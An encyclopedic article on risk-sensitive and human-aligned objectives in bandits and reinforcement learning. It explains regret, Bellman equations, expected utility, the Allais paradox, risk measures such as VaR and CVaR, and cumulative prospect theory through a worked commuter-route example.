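# Human-aligned objectives in bandits and reinforcement learning

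## Agents, long-run returns and why the average can mislead

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program, learns from experience how to act. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number measuring how well that step went, and in the standard formulation it tries to maximise its average total reward. Research on human-aligned objectives replaces this average with a score meant to rank uncertain results as one or more people would, including people who dread a rare disaster or mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its present form by combining reinforcement learning with a psychological model of choice under risk.

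Suppose a commuter has two routes to work. Route A always gets her there 4 minutes late. Route B gets her there on time on 95% of mornings and 60 minutes late on the other 5%. The average delay on B is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes, so an agent that minimises average delay will choose B every day. Many commuters would rather take A. *Weighted bandits* (Gopalan, Prashanth and colleagues, 2016) suggests that people would intuitively accept a slightly longer delay to avoid a small chance of a jam lasting hours, and *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar pair of routes. Neither paper surveyed travellers, so the preference for A is a plausible intuition rather than a finding. It presumably also depends on whether the commuter has a flight to catch or a quiet day at her desk.

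### Bandits, exploration and regret

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest setting in which an agent could learn such a choice. The agent faces a fixed set of options, or arms, each with its own unknown distribution of rewards. In every round it picks one arm and sees the reward from that arm, but not the rewards the others would have given. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the example of a news website that picks a headline for each new visitor and receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

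The agent learns only about the arm it chooses, so it has to explore, which means trying arms that do not currently look best. Rare events make this harder. A commuter who tries route B on ten mornings has a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of never meeting the jam, in which case she would estimate B's average delay at zero. If she meets it exactly once, she will estimate the average at 6 minutes, twice the true figure.

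Regret is how much worse the agent did than an agent that picked the best arm every round. Judged by average delay, B is the best arm and each morning on A adds one minute of regret, so taking A on 30 of 100 mornings gives a regret of 30 minutes. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero. An agent that keeps exploring every arm at a fixed rate cannot achieve this. Jeon and Van Roy (2024) proved this in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* for a bandit in which the agent must also learn what a person likes.

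Regret depends on the score used to compare the options. If a commuter prefers A, an algorithm that settles on B because of its better average keeps adding to her regret every morning. Gopalan and colleagues defined regret using a score other than the average, and pointed out that a standard bandit algorithm can then converge on the wrong arm.

### States, policies and returns

A Markov decision process, or MDP, extends the bandit by letting each choice affect later options. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything relevant about the past. In the traffic-light problem of Prashanth and colleagues, the state includes the length of the queue in each lane and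 the time since that lane's light turned red, and an action is a set of lights that can safely turn green together. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action.

The return is the reward that an agent collects over a whole run. For a task with an end, such as a single journey, it can be the plain total. For a task that goes on indefinitely the total may grow without limit, and there are two usual remedies. One is to discount, which gives the return

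r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.99, in an example from Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84. Discounting also has a reading in terms of survival: it amounts to assuming that the process stops at each step with probability 1 − γ. The other remedy is to divide the total by the number of steps and let that number grow, which gives the long-run average reward. Whichever version applies, the return is a random quantity, since the same policy can bring the commuter to work on time on Monday and an hour late on Tuesday.

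The long-run average reward needs careful interpretation because it involves two kinds of averaging. The first is over time, within one run. The second is the expectation, which averages the return over the different ways a run could turn out. The usual objective relies on this second average, since the agent seeks the policy with the highest expected return, whatever form the return takes.

The Bellman equation, the basis of much of the field, makes that search manageable. Write V(s) for the expected return from state s onwards under the best policy, R(s, a) for the expected reward of action a in state s, and s′ for the state that comes next. Then

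V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }.

Suppose that route B crosses a bridge, which a jam closes on one morning in twenty. A driver who meets the jam can wait, which makes her 60 minutes late, or turn back, which makes her 75 minutes late. Each minute late counts as a reward of −1, and γ is 1. The calculation runs backwards from the end. At the closed bridge, the value is the larger of −60 and −75, so she should wait and the value is −60. At home, the value is the larger of −4 (take A) and 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−60) = −3 (take B), so she should take B. The decision at home used only the values of the possible next states. Problems with thousands of states can be solved only because this method avoids listing every complete journey. An agent that does not know the probabilities can still use the equation. After each step, it moves its estimate of V(s) a little towards the reward it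 has just received plus γ times its estimate for the next state.

### What makes the expected return convenient

Expectation is additive, meaning that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even if a jam on one road makes a jam on the next more likely. The value of a journey is therefore the value of the next step plus the value of the rest.

The average is also linear in the probabilities. A commuter who takes B with probability p and A otherwise has an average delay of 4 − p minutes. This is a straight line in p, so its lowest point is at one end and she gains nothing by randomising. For an MDP with an expected-reward or expected-utility objective, there is always a best policy that does not randomise, but Prashanth and colleagues warn that this need not hold for the score they adopt. The Bellman equation can also fail for scores that lack these properties.

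The average is sometimes the right target as well as the easy one. Over 220 working days, route A takes exactly 880 minutes and route B takes 660 on average. If only the yearly total matters to the commuter, B is a strong choice, although it takes longer than A in about one year in seven, when there are at least 15 jams. The average misleads when single mornings matter, because nineteen punctual arrivals do not make up for a missed flight. So the average and the commuter's preferences differ partly because of what is counted as the outcome, a single morning or the whole year.

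Prashanth and colleagues also object that a tiny error in a probability can reverse a decision based on averages. An investor who goes by averages prefers a sure gain of $11 to a 0.1% chance of $10,000, but switches when the chance rises to 0.2%. The same happens with the routes. If the chance of the jam rises from 5% to 7%, B's average becomes 4.2 minutes, which is worse than A's. This objection seems weaker, because any score that trades probability against size has such a tipping point somewhere. The example shows that rare, large outcomes make decisions fragile when the probabilities come from data, but it gives no strong reason to think that a different score would fix this.

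### The human-centred problem

Prashanth and colleagues describe an agent that controls a system with long-term outcomes and must match those outcomes as closely as possible to the preferences of one or more people. Their example is a city that sets its traffic lights to satisfy travellers. The outcomes are delays, and a rule must turn each policy's distribution of delays into a single number before an algorithm can compare two policies.

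This leaves three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what score the distribution of returns should receive. This is a question about values and psychology, and the average is only one possible answer. The second is how an agent can find a policy with a high score, which is a question about algorithms and gets harder as the score differs more from the average. For instance, a sample mean is enough to estimate an expected delay, but the score in the 2015 paper requires an estimate of the entire distribution. The third is where the score comes from, since people don't have a ready formula for their own attitude to delay.

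The paper's experiment assumed an answer to the last of these questions. It simulated the roads and described drivers' attitudes to risk using median estimates that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. Jeon and Van Roy instead make the source of the score part of the learning problem. Their agent never observes its reward. It sees the results of its actions and can ask a person which results they like, but it loses one unit of reward for each question. An agent that does all its exploring at the start and then acts on what it has learned accumulates regret in proportion to time, because there is always some chance that it stopped exploring with a wrong belief about which option is best.

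A failure in any one of the three can look like a failure in another. If commuters dislike the route an app suggests, the score may be wrong, the search may have stopped at a poor policy, or the score may fit a different group of people.

### Expected utility as a first repair

The oldest alternative to the plain average is to average a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the person. The agent then maximises the expected value of u. For delays it is simpler to use a penalty, which the agent minimises. Suppose a delay of d minutes has a penalty of d². Route A's penalty is then 16 every day, while route B's is 0.05 × 3,600 = 180 on average, so A is much better. A much less curved penalty would still favour A. If the penalty is dᵏ, A is better whenever 15ᵏ exceeds 20, which means k above about 1.11. So a commuter who prefers A is not minimising her average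 delay, but she may still be maximising expected utility.

Expected utility also has a justification that most scores lack. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from four conditions on preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state them for agents that learn:

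- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: a preference for X over Y survives when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in the ranking, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

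Of the four conditions, independence matters most for attitudes to risk. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, a coin toss gives a fruit on heads and chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer the toss with the apple to the same toss with the banana, because the chocolate is common to both and should not affect the choice. The theorem is that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u whose expected value ranks every lottery as the person does. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

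For an agent that acts over many steps, this does not yet give the familiar sum of rewards. Suppose the commuter's penalty is the square of her total delay over a day. After a punctual morning, an evening delay of 10 minutes adds 100 to the penalty. After a morning delay of 10 minutes, the same evening delay raises the penalty from 100 to 400, adding 300. No fixed penalty per evening minute can express this, although the agent can avoid the problem if its state includes the delay so far. Bowling and colleagues identify the extra condition under which rewards that depend only on the latest step are enough. Roughly, putting the same step before two possible futures must scale the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, found that a weaker requirement, that preferences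 have no memory, gives a reward for each step plus a multiplier on the future return, and that the plain sum needs a stronger requirement.

These results bear on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which states that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. The hypothesis holds for preferences that satisfy the five conditions and fails for others. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) focuses on the exceptions, such as goals whose parts a person cannot compare, and recommends staying open to other ways of describing an agent's purpose.

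### The Allais contradiction

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known objection to expected utility in 1953. Prashanth and colleagues restate it with four policies for a set of traffic lights. The outcome of each policy is its throughput, the number of vehicles that reach their destination per unit of time.

| Policy | Throughput (probability) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 |
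| 2 | 10,000 (10%), 1,000 (89%), 100 (1%) | 1,891 |
| 3 | 1,000 (11%), 100 (89%) | 199 |
| 4 | 10,000 (10%), 100 (90%) | 1,090 |

Offered 1 or 2, people usually choose 1, according to the paper. Offered 3 or 4, they usually choose 4. Suppose that a utility function u accounts for both choices. The choice of 1 over 2 means that

u(1,000) > 0.10 u(10,000) + 0.89 u(1,000) + 0.01 u(100).

Subtract 0.89 u(1,000) from both sides:

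0.11 u(1,000) > 0.10 u(10,000) + 0.01 u(100).

The choice of 4 over 3 means that

0.10 u(10,000) + 0.90 u(100) > 0.11 u(1,000) + 0.89 u(100).

Subtract 0.89 u(100) from both sides:

0.10 u(10,000) + 0.01 u(100) > 0.11 u(1,000).

The second and fourth lines contradict each other. The argument holds for any u, even one that does not increase with throughput, so changing the curvature of u cannot remove the contradiction.

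Choosing policies 1 and 4 conflicts with independence, which requires ignoring the part that two options share. Policies 1 and 2 share an 89% chance of a throughput of 1,000. In the remaining 11% of cases, policy 1 gives 1,000 and policy 2 gives a gamble, with ten chances in eleven of 10,000 and one in eleven of 100. Policies 3 and 4 offer the same choice in the remaining 11%, but their shared part is 100 instead of 1,000. Someone who ignores the shared part will choose 1 and 3, or 2 and 4. People who choose 1 and 4 seem to care that policy 1 removes all doubt, which policy 3 does not.

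The algebra is not in dispute, but how often people choose this way is less certain. The 2015 paper asserts the pattern for throughputs but does not test it. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) re-examines a related version of the paradox, the common ratio effect. In that version, people prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, even though the second pair only divides both chances by four. A 2023 review found results consistent with the effect in 78% of 143 studies. However, people choose with some randomness, which biases the usual test against expected utility.

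Slips in choice can produce the Allais pattern even in a person who obeys expected utility and mildly prefers the safer option. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so slips become more common. If she picks the safer option 80% of the time in the first pair and 60% in the second, she will show the Allais pattern in 32% of trials (0.8 × 0.4) and its mirror image in only 12% (0.2 × 0.6). Experiments that avoid this bias by asking people to put a value on each lottery found little support for the effect in aggregate and large differences between individuals. These results weaken the case for one universal departure from expected utility more than the case for learning each person's attitude separately. They don't show whether the version with the four traffic policies would hold up under the same method.

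The contradiction also depends on the assumption that the utility u is a function only of the throughput that actually occurs. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) lets utility also depend on what would have happened under the other choice, and shows for the common-ratio version that the usual pattern then no longer violates independence. A throughput of 100 under policy 2 may be worse than the same 100 under policy 4, because after policy 2 the planner knows that policy 1 would have delivered 1,000. The derivation therefore shows only that no utility function of the realised outcome alone fits the pattern. Counterfactual utility is hard for a learning agent to use in practice, because in a bandit problem the agent never observes the reward that the other arm would have given.

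Bowling and colleagues offer a different reply that leaves the conditions unchanged. They hold that the goals a person expresses are distinct from the behaviour that results when people pursue them, so experiments on human irrationality need not count against expected reward as an account of goals. On that view, the person who chose policies 1 and 4 may have made a mistake. Prashanth and colleagues instead try to match the choices themselves. To reproduce them from realised outcomes alone, an agent needs a score that is not linear in the probabilities. Prashanth and colleagues take their score from cumulative prospect theory, which transforms the probabilities before averaging.

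## Risk measures that score a whole distribution

A risk measure turns a whole distribution of outcomes into one number. The average is the simplest, and the worst possible outcome is the most cautious. Neither suits every decision. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) point out in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that a self-driving car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. Finance and control engineering have several measures between these extremes, all simpler than cumulative prospect theory. In the formulas below, Z is the delay of a trip in minutes, so a lower score is better. For rewards, the signs reverse.

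### Five scores for a delay

Mean-variance adds a penalty for spread to the average:

E[Z] + β · Var[Z].

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and β sets its weight. Route A's delay never changes, so its variance is 0. Route B's is 0.95 × (0 − 3)² + 0.05 × (60 − 3)² = 171. The scores are 4 for A and 3 + 171β for B, so A is better once β exceeds 1/171, or about 0.006. The economist Harry Markowitz introduced this approach in the 1950s for choosing investments. Oddly, a surprisingly short trip adds to the variance just as a surprisingly long one does.

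Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest delay that trips exceed with a probability of at most α:

VaR_α(Z) = min{ z : P(Z > z) ≤ α }.

At the 10% level, value at risk is 4 minutes for route A and 0 for route B, because the jam occurs on only 5% of mornings. At the 4% level, B's value at risk is 60 minutes. The measure depends on a single point of the distribution, so at the 10% level B would still score 0 however long the jam lasted.

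Conditional value at risk (CVaR) deals with this by averaging over the whole tail:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(Z) du.

CVaR is the average delay over the worst share α of trips. Half of route B's worst 10% of trips are jams and half are punctual, so its CVaR at α = 10% is 30 minutes, compared with 4 for A. For any α of at least 5%, B's CVaR is 3/α minutes, so A scores better whenever α is below 75%.

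Banks call the measure expected shortfall, and some papers label it by the confidence level (90%) instead of the tail share (10%). The Bank for International Settlements, which publishes banking standards, uses a common short definition, the average of all losses exceeding the VaR. Applied literally to route B at the 10% level, this definition gives 60 minutes instead of 30, because B's VaR is 0 and every delay above 0 is a full jam. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) states that the two definitions agree when the distribution is continuous, which B's is not.

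CVaR can also be read as pessimism about probabilities. It is the highest average delay an opponent could produce if he could multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still added up to 1. With α = 10%, he could raise the chance of the jam from 5% to 50%, and half of 60 is again 30. A planner who suspects she has underestimated the jam's frequency might like CVaR for that reason alone.

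Entropic risk averages an exponential penalty and then converts the result back into minutes:

(1/θ) · log E[e^{θZ}], with θ > 0.

For route B at θ = 0.1 per minute, the expectation is 0.95 + 0.05 × e⁶, or about 21.1. Its logarithm is about 3.05, and dividing by θ gives a score of about 30.5 minutes. Route A again scores 4. A commuter using this measure would treat route B like a guaranteed delay of about half an hour. Every outcome affects the score, but the weight on a delay grows exponentially with its length. As θ falls to zero, the score approaches the average, and as θ grows, it approaches the worst case.

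When θ is small, entropic risk is close to E[Z] + (θ/2) · Var[Z], which is mean-variance again. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Expectation* that mean-variance is only the limit of very weak risk aversion, because it leaves out everything about the distribution except its mean and variance. For route B, the approximation gives a score of 11.6 at θ = 0.1, while the exact score is 30.5. Even at θ = 0.01, the approximate score of 3.86 ranks B better than A, while the exact score of 4.03 ranks it worse.

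Distortion risk measures are a whole family. They pass the probability of exceeding each delay through an increasing function g, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, before adding up:

ρ_g(Z) = ∫₀^∞ g(P(Z > x)) dx.

With g(u) = u, this is the ordinary average. Wan, Li and Wu (2026) note in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* that CVaR also belongs to the family, with g(u) = min(u/α, 1) for a tail share α. VaR results from a g that jumps from 0 to 1 at α. Setting g(u) = 1 − (1 − u)² gives the average of the longer of two independent delays, and B's score is then 5.85.

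The routes show how a distortion g affects a choice. The chance that B's delay exceeds x is 5% for every x from 0 up to 60, so B's score is 60 × g(0.05). Route A scores 4 under any g. The commuter's choice therefore depends only on g(0.05). She should choose A if g(0.05) is above 4/60, meaning that she treats a 5% chance as though it were more than about 6.7%.

Distortion measures can also reproduce the Allais pattern, which entropic risk cannot do because it ranks options by expected utility. For example, a planner could score each of the four traffic policies by adding 5% of its average throughput to 95% of its average throughput in the worst 10% of cases. This score is a distortion measure because a weighted average of two distortion functions is also a distortion function. Policy 1 scores 1,000 against 959 for policy 2, and policy 4 scores 150 against 105 for policy 3, so the planner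 chooses policies 1 and 4, as people are said to do.

### Dominance and coherence

One route has first-order stochastic dominance over another if, for every length of delay, its chance of a longer delay is no higher, and for some length it is lower. Everyone who prefers shorter delays should then prefer that route, whatever their attitude to risk. A route has second-order dominance if all expected-utility maximisers who prefer shorter delays and dislike risk agree that it is at least as good as the other. Föllmer and Weber show that this is equivalent to having a CVaR at least as good at every tail share. Neither test ranks routes A and B, since A's CVaR is better for tail shares below 75% and B's is better above.

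Mean-variance fails even the easier test. Majumdar and Pavone compare two robot controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4, so the first is never worse and sometimes better. With β = 1, the first scores 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 and the second scores 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375. A robot that minimises the score will choose the second controller, because the first controller's lower cost under the first disturbance raises the variance by more than it lowers the mean.

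The same thing can happen to the commuter. With β = 1, route B scores 174, so she would rather take a road that is 60 minutes late every day, which scores 60. If a route has a chance p of a delay x and is otherwise punctual, a certain delay of x gets the better score whenever β · p · x exceeds 1. A long enough delay meets this condition for any positive β, so a smaller β only raises the delay at which the problem appears.

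The Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch made a similar argument against mean-variance in 1969. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) illustrates it with two lottery tickets. Each loses 5 half the time and otherwise wins, with one paying 25 and the other 45. The means are 10 and 20 and the variances 225 and 625, so an investor who subtracts 0.025 times the variance from the mean is indifferent between them. Nobody should be, because the second ticket has the same odds and the same loss but a larger prize. Borch concluded that mean-variance should not be applied in practice. Johnstone and Lindley think this conclusion is too strong. Mean-variance rankings can agree with expected utility if, for example, all payoffs are normally distributed, and an analyst can also discard dominated options before computing any variances. In both cases the final ranking still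 depends only on the mean and variance, and travel times on a route with a rare jam are far from normally distributed.

Dominance is a minimum. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed a stricter standard of four properties and called measures that satisfy them coherent. For delays or costs, the properties are:

- Monotonicity: if one option costs no more than another whatever happens, its score is no higher.
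- Translation invariance: adding a fixed cost to every outcome adds the same amount to the score.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
- Subadditivity: the score of two risks taken together is at most the sum of their separate scores.

Mean-variance satisfies only translation invariance. Majumdar and Pavone list it as failing that too, but adding a constant leaves the variance unchanged. Value at risk fails subadditivity. At the 10% level, one morning on route B has a value at risk of 0. Over three independent mornings, the chance of at least one jam is 14%, so the total delay has a value at risk of 60 minutes, even though the three separate values sum to 0. The CVaR of the same total is about 64 minutes, which is less than three times the single-morning CVaR of 30 minutes.

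Entropic risk satisfies neither positive homogeneity nor subadditivity. If the jam lasts 120 minutes instead of 60, B's CVaR doubles to 60, but its entropic risk roughly triples, from 30.5 to 90. The two measures nearly agreed at 60 minutes only because of the parameters we happened to choose.

| Measure | Route A | Route B | First-order dominance | Second-order dominance | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
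| Average | 4 | 3 | respects | respects | yes |
| Mean-variance, β = 0.01 | 4 | 4.71 | can violate | can violate | no |
| VaR, 10% level | 4 | 0 | respects | can violate | no |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 4 | 30 | respects | respects | yes |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.1 | 4 | 30.5 | respects | respects | no |
| Average of the longer of two delays | 4 | 5.85 | respects | respects | yes |

A distortion measure is coherent only if g is concave, meaning that its slope never increases. VaR's g has a jump that breaks this rule, so VaR is not coherent. As a result, VaR at the 10% level ranks B above a third route that is always 3 minutes late, even though that route has the same average as B without the risk.

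Whether failing coherence is a defect depends on which property fails. Violating monotonicity seems indefensible, but violating positive homogeneity is more debatable. Majumdar and Pavone defend positive homogeneity as a change of units, like quoting a cost in cents instead of dollars, although entropic risk also allows a change of units if θ is rescaled to match. With θ fixed, entropic risk doesn't generally double when a jam really lasts twice as long, and many commuters would agree that such a jam isn't exactly twice as bad. Föllmer and Weber question positive homogeneity in finance because it means an acceptable position stays acceptable however many times larger it becomes. They prefer the broader class of convex measures, which still reward diversification and include entropic risk.

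### Uses in regulation and engineering

These measures are easy to explain and audit. A city can tell travellers that it times its traffic lights to shorten the worst 10% of journeys, and travellers can check the claim against a log of journey times. Value at risk is even easier to state as an ordinary promise, such as "no more than one trip in ten will be over 15 minutes late". *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan, 2022) describes bandit algorithms for several of these measures.

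Regulators require the use of two of these measures, expected shortfall and value at risk (VaR). Under the rules of the Bank for International Settlements, banks that use their own market-risk models must compute expected shortfall daily at the 97.5th percentile, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the banking guidelines switched from VaR to expected shortfall in 2014. European insurance law still uses VaR. *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, a page from the European Union's insurance authority, EIOPA, states that an insurer's capital must correspond to the VaR at 99.5% confidence over one year.

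Statistical robustness is one argument for continuing to use VaR. Föllmer and Weber explain that a quantile, such as VaR, is robust to small changes in the distribution, while CVaR is sensitive to the tail by design. One mistaken record of a three-day traffic jam could change a road's CVaR considerably without changing its VaR. A correct record of the same jam would have the same effect, so robustness is useful only if extreme data are more likely to be errors than evidence of real risk.

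Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that certifies robots and demands a deposit to cover any damage a robot may cause. They argue that the deposit should have the four properties of coherence and two more. It should depend only on the distribution of costs, and when two costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for both should equal the sum of the separate deposits. The measures that satisfy all six properties are the distortion measures with a concave g, or equivalently the weighted averages of CVaR at different tail shares. The argument is persuasive for a fleet of delivery robots, where low costs from one robot can offset high costs from another. It is weaker for low-level control, as they concede. A humanoid robot that must keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target cannot do the two tasks separately, so it is unclear what a separate score for each would mean.

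### Limits as descriptions of people

The deposit also illustrates that these properties describe what a supervisor should demand, which may differ from what people want. Majumdar and Pavone connect coherent measures' pessimism about probabilities to ambiguity aversion, the dislike people show in experiments for gambles with unknown odds. In other respects, coherent measures match human choices poorly.

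One problem is that the measures above have no reference point, the outcome against which a person counts gains and losses. A commuter who expects to be 4 minutes late may see route B as a 95% chance of gaining 4 minutes and a 5% chance of losing 56. Her neighbour, who expects to be punctual, sees route A as a certain loss. They might well choose differently, but every measure above uses the same list of delays for both and would rank the routes the same way. Under translation invariance, moving the zero point shifts every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.

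Another is that each measure, once its parameter is set, has a fixed attitude to risk. Any coherent measure that depends only on the distribution, apart from the average itself, gives an uncertain delay a worse score than a certain delay with the same mean. Yet a commuter who takes route A to avoid a 5% chance of a jam might also accept a 95% chance of a 60-minute delay over a certain 57 minutes, hoping to be lucky. Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-centric Bandits*, use a distortion function that allows both choices:

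g(u) = exp(−(−ln u)^b).

With b = 0.5, it turns a 5% chance into about 18% and a 95% chance into about 80%. Route B then scores 10.6 minutes, worse than A, while the 95% chance of an hour's delay scores 48 minutes, better than a certain delay of 57 minutes. The curve is an inverted S rather than concave, so the measure isn't coherent. No distortion measure can be coherent and also produce this pattern of choices.

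Someone must also choose the parameter. For routes A and B the choice of tail share hardly matters, because CVaR favours A at any share below 75%. But if A were always 20 minutes late, a share of 10% would favour A (20 minutes against 30) and a share of 20% would favour B (20 minutes against 15). The definition of CVaR doesn't help to choose between these shares, and if the designer chooses, the result reflects the designer's caution rather than the commuter's. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning a distortion measure that explains how people evaluate risk in a given application. Even a well-fitted distortion measure would have no reference point. Cumulative prospect theory, which is more general, adds one and distorts probabilities separately for gains and losses.

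## Cumulative prospect theory as a model of human preference

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) is a mathematical model of how people choose between risky options. It treats each outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, converts the gains and losses into subjective values, and adds these up using weights that differ from the true probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman developed it in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) from the prospect theory they had published in 1979. They intended it to describe how people choose and did not claim that people ought to choose this way.

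### Values for gains and losses

The reference point x₀ is the outcome that a person treats as neutral. For a commuter it might be arriving on time, or arriving when she usually does. The most common value functions are

u⁺(x) = (x − x₀)^0.88 for a gain (x ≥ x₀),

u⁻(x) = 2.25 · (x₀ − x)^0.88 for a loss (x < x₀).

Both numbers are positive, and the score is the first minus the second. The exponent 0.88 and the factor 2.25 are median estimates from Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with 25 students.

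An exponent below 1 produces diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a change matters less the further it is from the reference point. For a commuter whose reference point is punctuality, the first 10 minutes of delay reduce value by 17.1 units, while going from 50 to 60 minutes late reduces it by 12.2. Someone who will be 50 minutes late anyway therefore has less to lose by risking another 10. On its own, diminishing sensitivity makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses.

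The factor 2.25, usually written λ, represents loss aversion. A loss of 10 minutes hurts 2.25 times as much as a gain of 10 minutes pleases. This factor can change the ranking of options only when some outcomes are gains and others are losses. If every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies every option's score equally.

### Weights for probabilities

CPT passes probabilities through a weighting function w, which rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. Tversky and Kahneman used

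w(p) = p^η / (p^η + (1 − p)^η)^(1/η),

with a median η of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. These values give the following weights:

| Probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 13.2% | 11.1% |
| 25% | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 45.4% |
| 95% | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 94.5% |

The curve is an inverted S, steep at both ends and flatter in the middle. Tversky and Kahneman again explain the shape by diminishing sensitivity, now measured from two boundaries, impossibility and certainty. Raising the chance of a prize from 0% to 10%, or from 90% to 100%, matters more to people than raising it from 30% to 40%.

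A common alternative, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998, is

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^η), with η between 0 and 1.

Tatlı and colleagues used this distortion function. It leaves a probability of about 37% unchanged whatever the value of η, raises smaller probabilities and lowers larger ones. The two formulas have similar shapes, and there is little evidence for either at very low or very high probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman reported that their function fits well between 5% and 95%, and warned that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it.

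### The complete score

For a random outcome X, such as the return of a policy, the CPT value is

C(X) = ∫₀^∞ w⁺(P(u⁺(X) > z)) dz − ∫₀^∞ w⁻(P(u⁻(X) > z)) dz,

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses, u⁺ is zero for losses and u⁻ is zero for gains. Each integral is the operation behind the distortion risk measures, applied to subjective values instead of minutes. If w leaves probabilities alone, the first integral is the average value of the gains and the second is the average value of the losses.

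With a finite list of outcomes, the integrals become sums. Order the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to x_K, with probabilities p₁ to p_K, and let the first l of them be losses. Then

C(X) = Σ (i = l+1 to K) u⁺(xᵢ) · [w⁺(pᵢ + … + p_K) − w⁺(pᵢ₊₁ + … + p_K)]
− Σ (i = 1 to l) u⁻(xᵢ) · [w⁻(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w⁻(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)].

The weight on a gain is w⁺ of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w⁺ of the chance of doing better. The weight on a loss is w⁻ of the chance of doing at least that badly, minus w⁻ of the chance of doing worse. These chances are sums of outcome probabilities, and an empty sum counts as zero.

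Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the formula with a die. A player wins the number of dollars shown if it is even and pays that number if it is odd. The average result is a win of 50 cents. With the median parameters and a reference point of zero, the calculation is:

| Outcome | Probability | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 16.7% | 23.9% | 4.84 | 1.16 |
| +4 | 16.7% | 9.7% | 3.39 | 0.33 |
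| +2 | 16.7% | 8.5% | 1.84 | 0.16 |
| −1 | 16.7% | 10.5% | −2.25 | −0.24 |
| −3 | 16.7% | 11.9% | −5.92 | −0.70 |
| −5 | 16.7% | 23.1% | −9.27 | −2.14 |

The total is about −1.4, so a person with these parameters would decline to play. The best and worst results have the same probability as the others but receive about twice the weight. The weights add up to 88% because gains and losses have separate weighting functions. When the outcomes are all gains or all losses, the weights add up to 100%.

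### Why the weights are cumulative

The 1979 theory applied the weighting function to the probability of each outcome separately. Fennema and Wakker (1997), in *Original and Cumulative Prospect Theory*, illustrate the problem with a lottery that pays −10, 0, 10 and so on up to 180, each with a probability of 5%. The average payment is 85. If the weight of a 5% chance exceeds 5%, as experiments usually find, all twenty outcomes receive too much weight. The theory then implies that people value the lottery above a sure 85, which Fennema and Wakker consider very implausible.

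The twenty outcomes each get a weight of about 13%, so the weights add up to 2.6. Using the 1992 value function, the lottery scores about 126, while a sure 85 scores 50 and a sure 180 scores 97. The lottery therefore scores higher than a guarantee of its own top prize, which violates first-order stochastic dominance. The 1979 paper covered only lotteries with at most two nonzero outcomes, but its formula can violate dominance even for those. The original theory dealt with this by assuming that people discard obviously dominated options before weighing the rest. An agent whose returns can take thousands of values needs a formula that satisfies dominance without that extra step.

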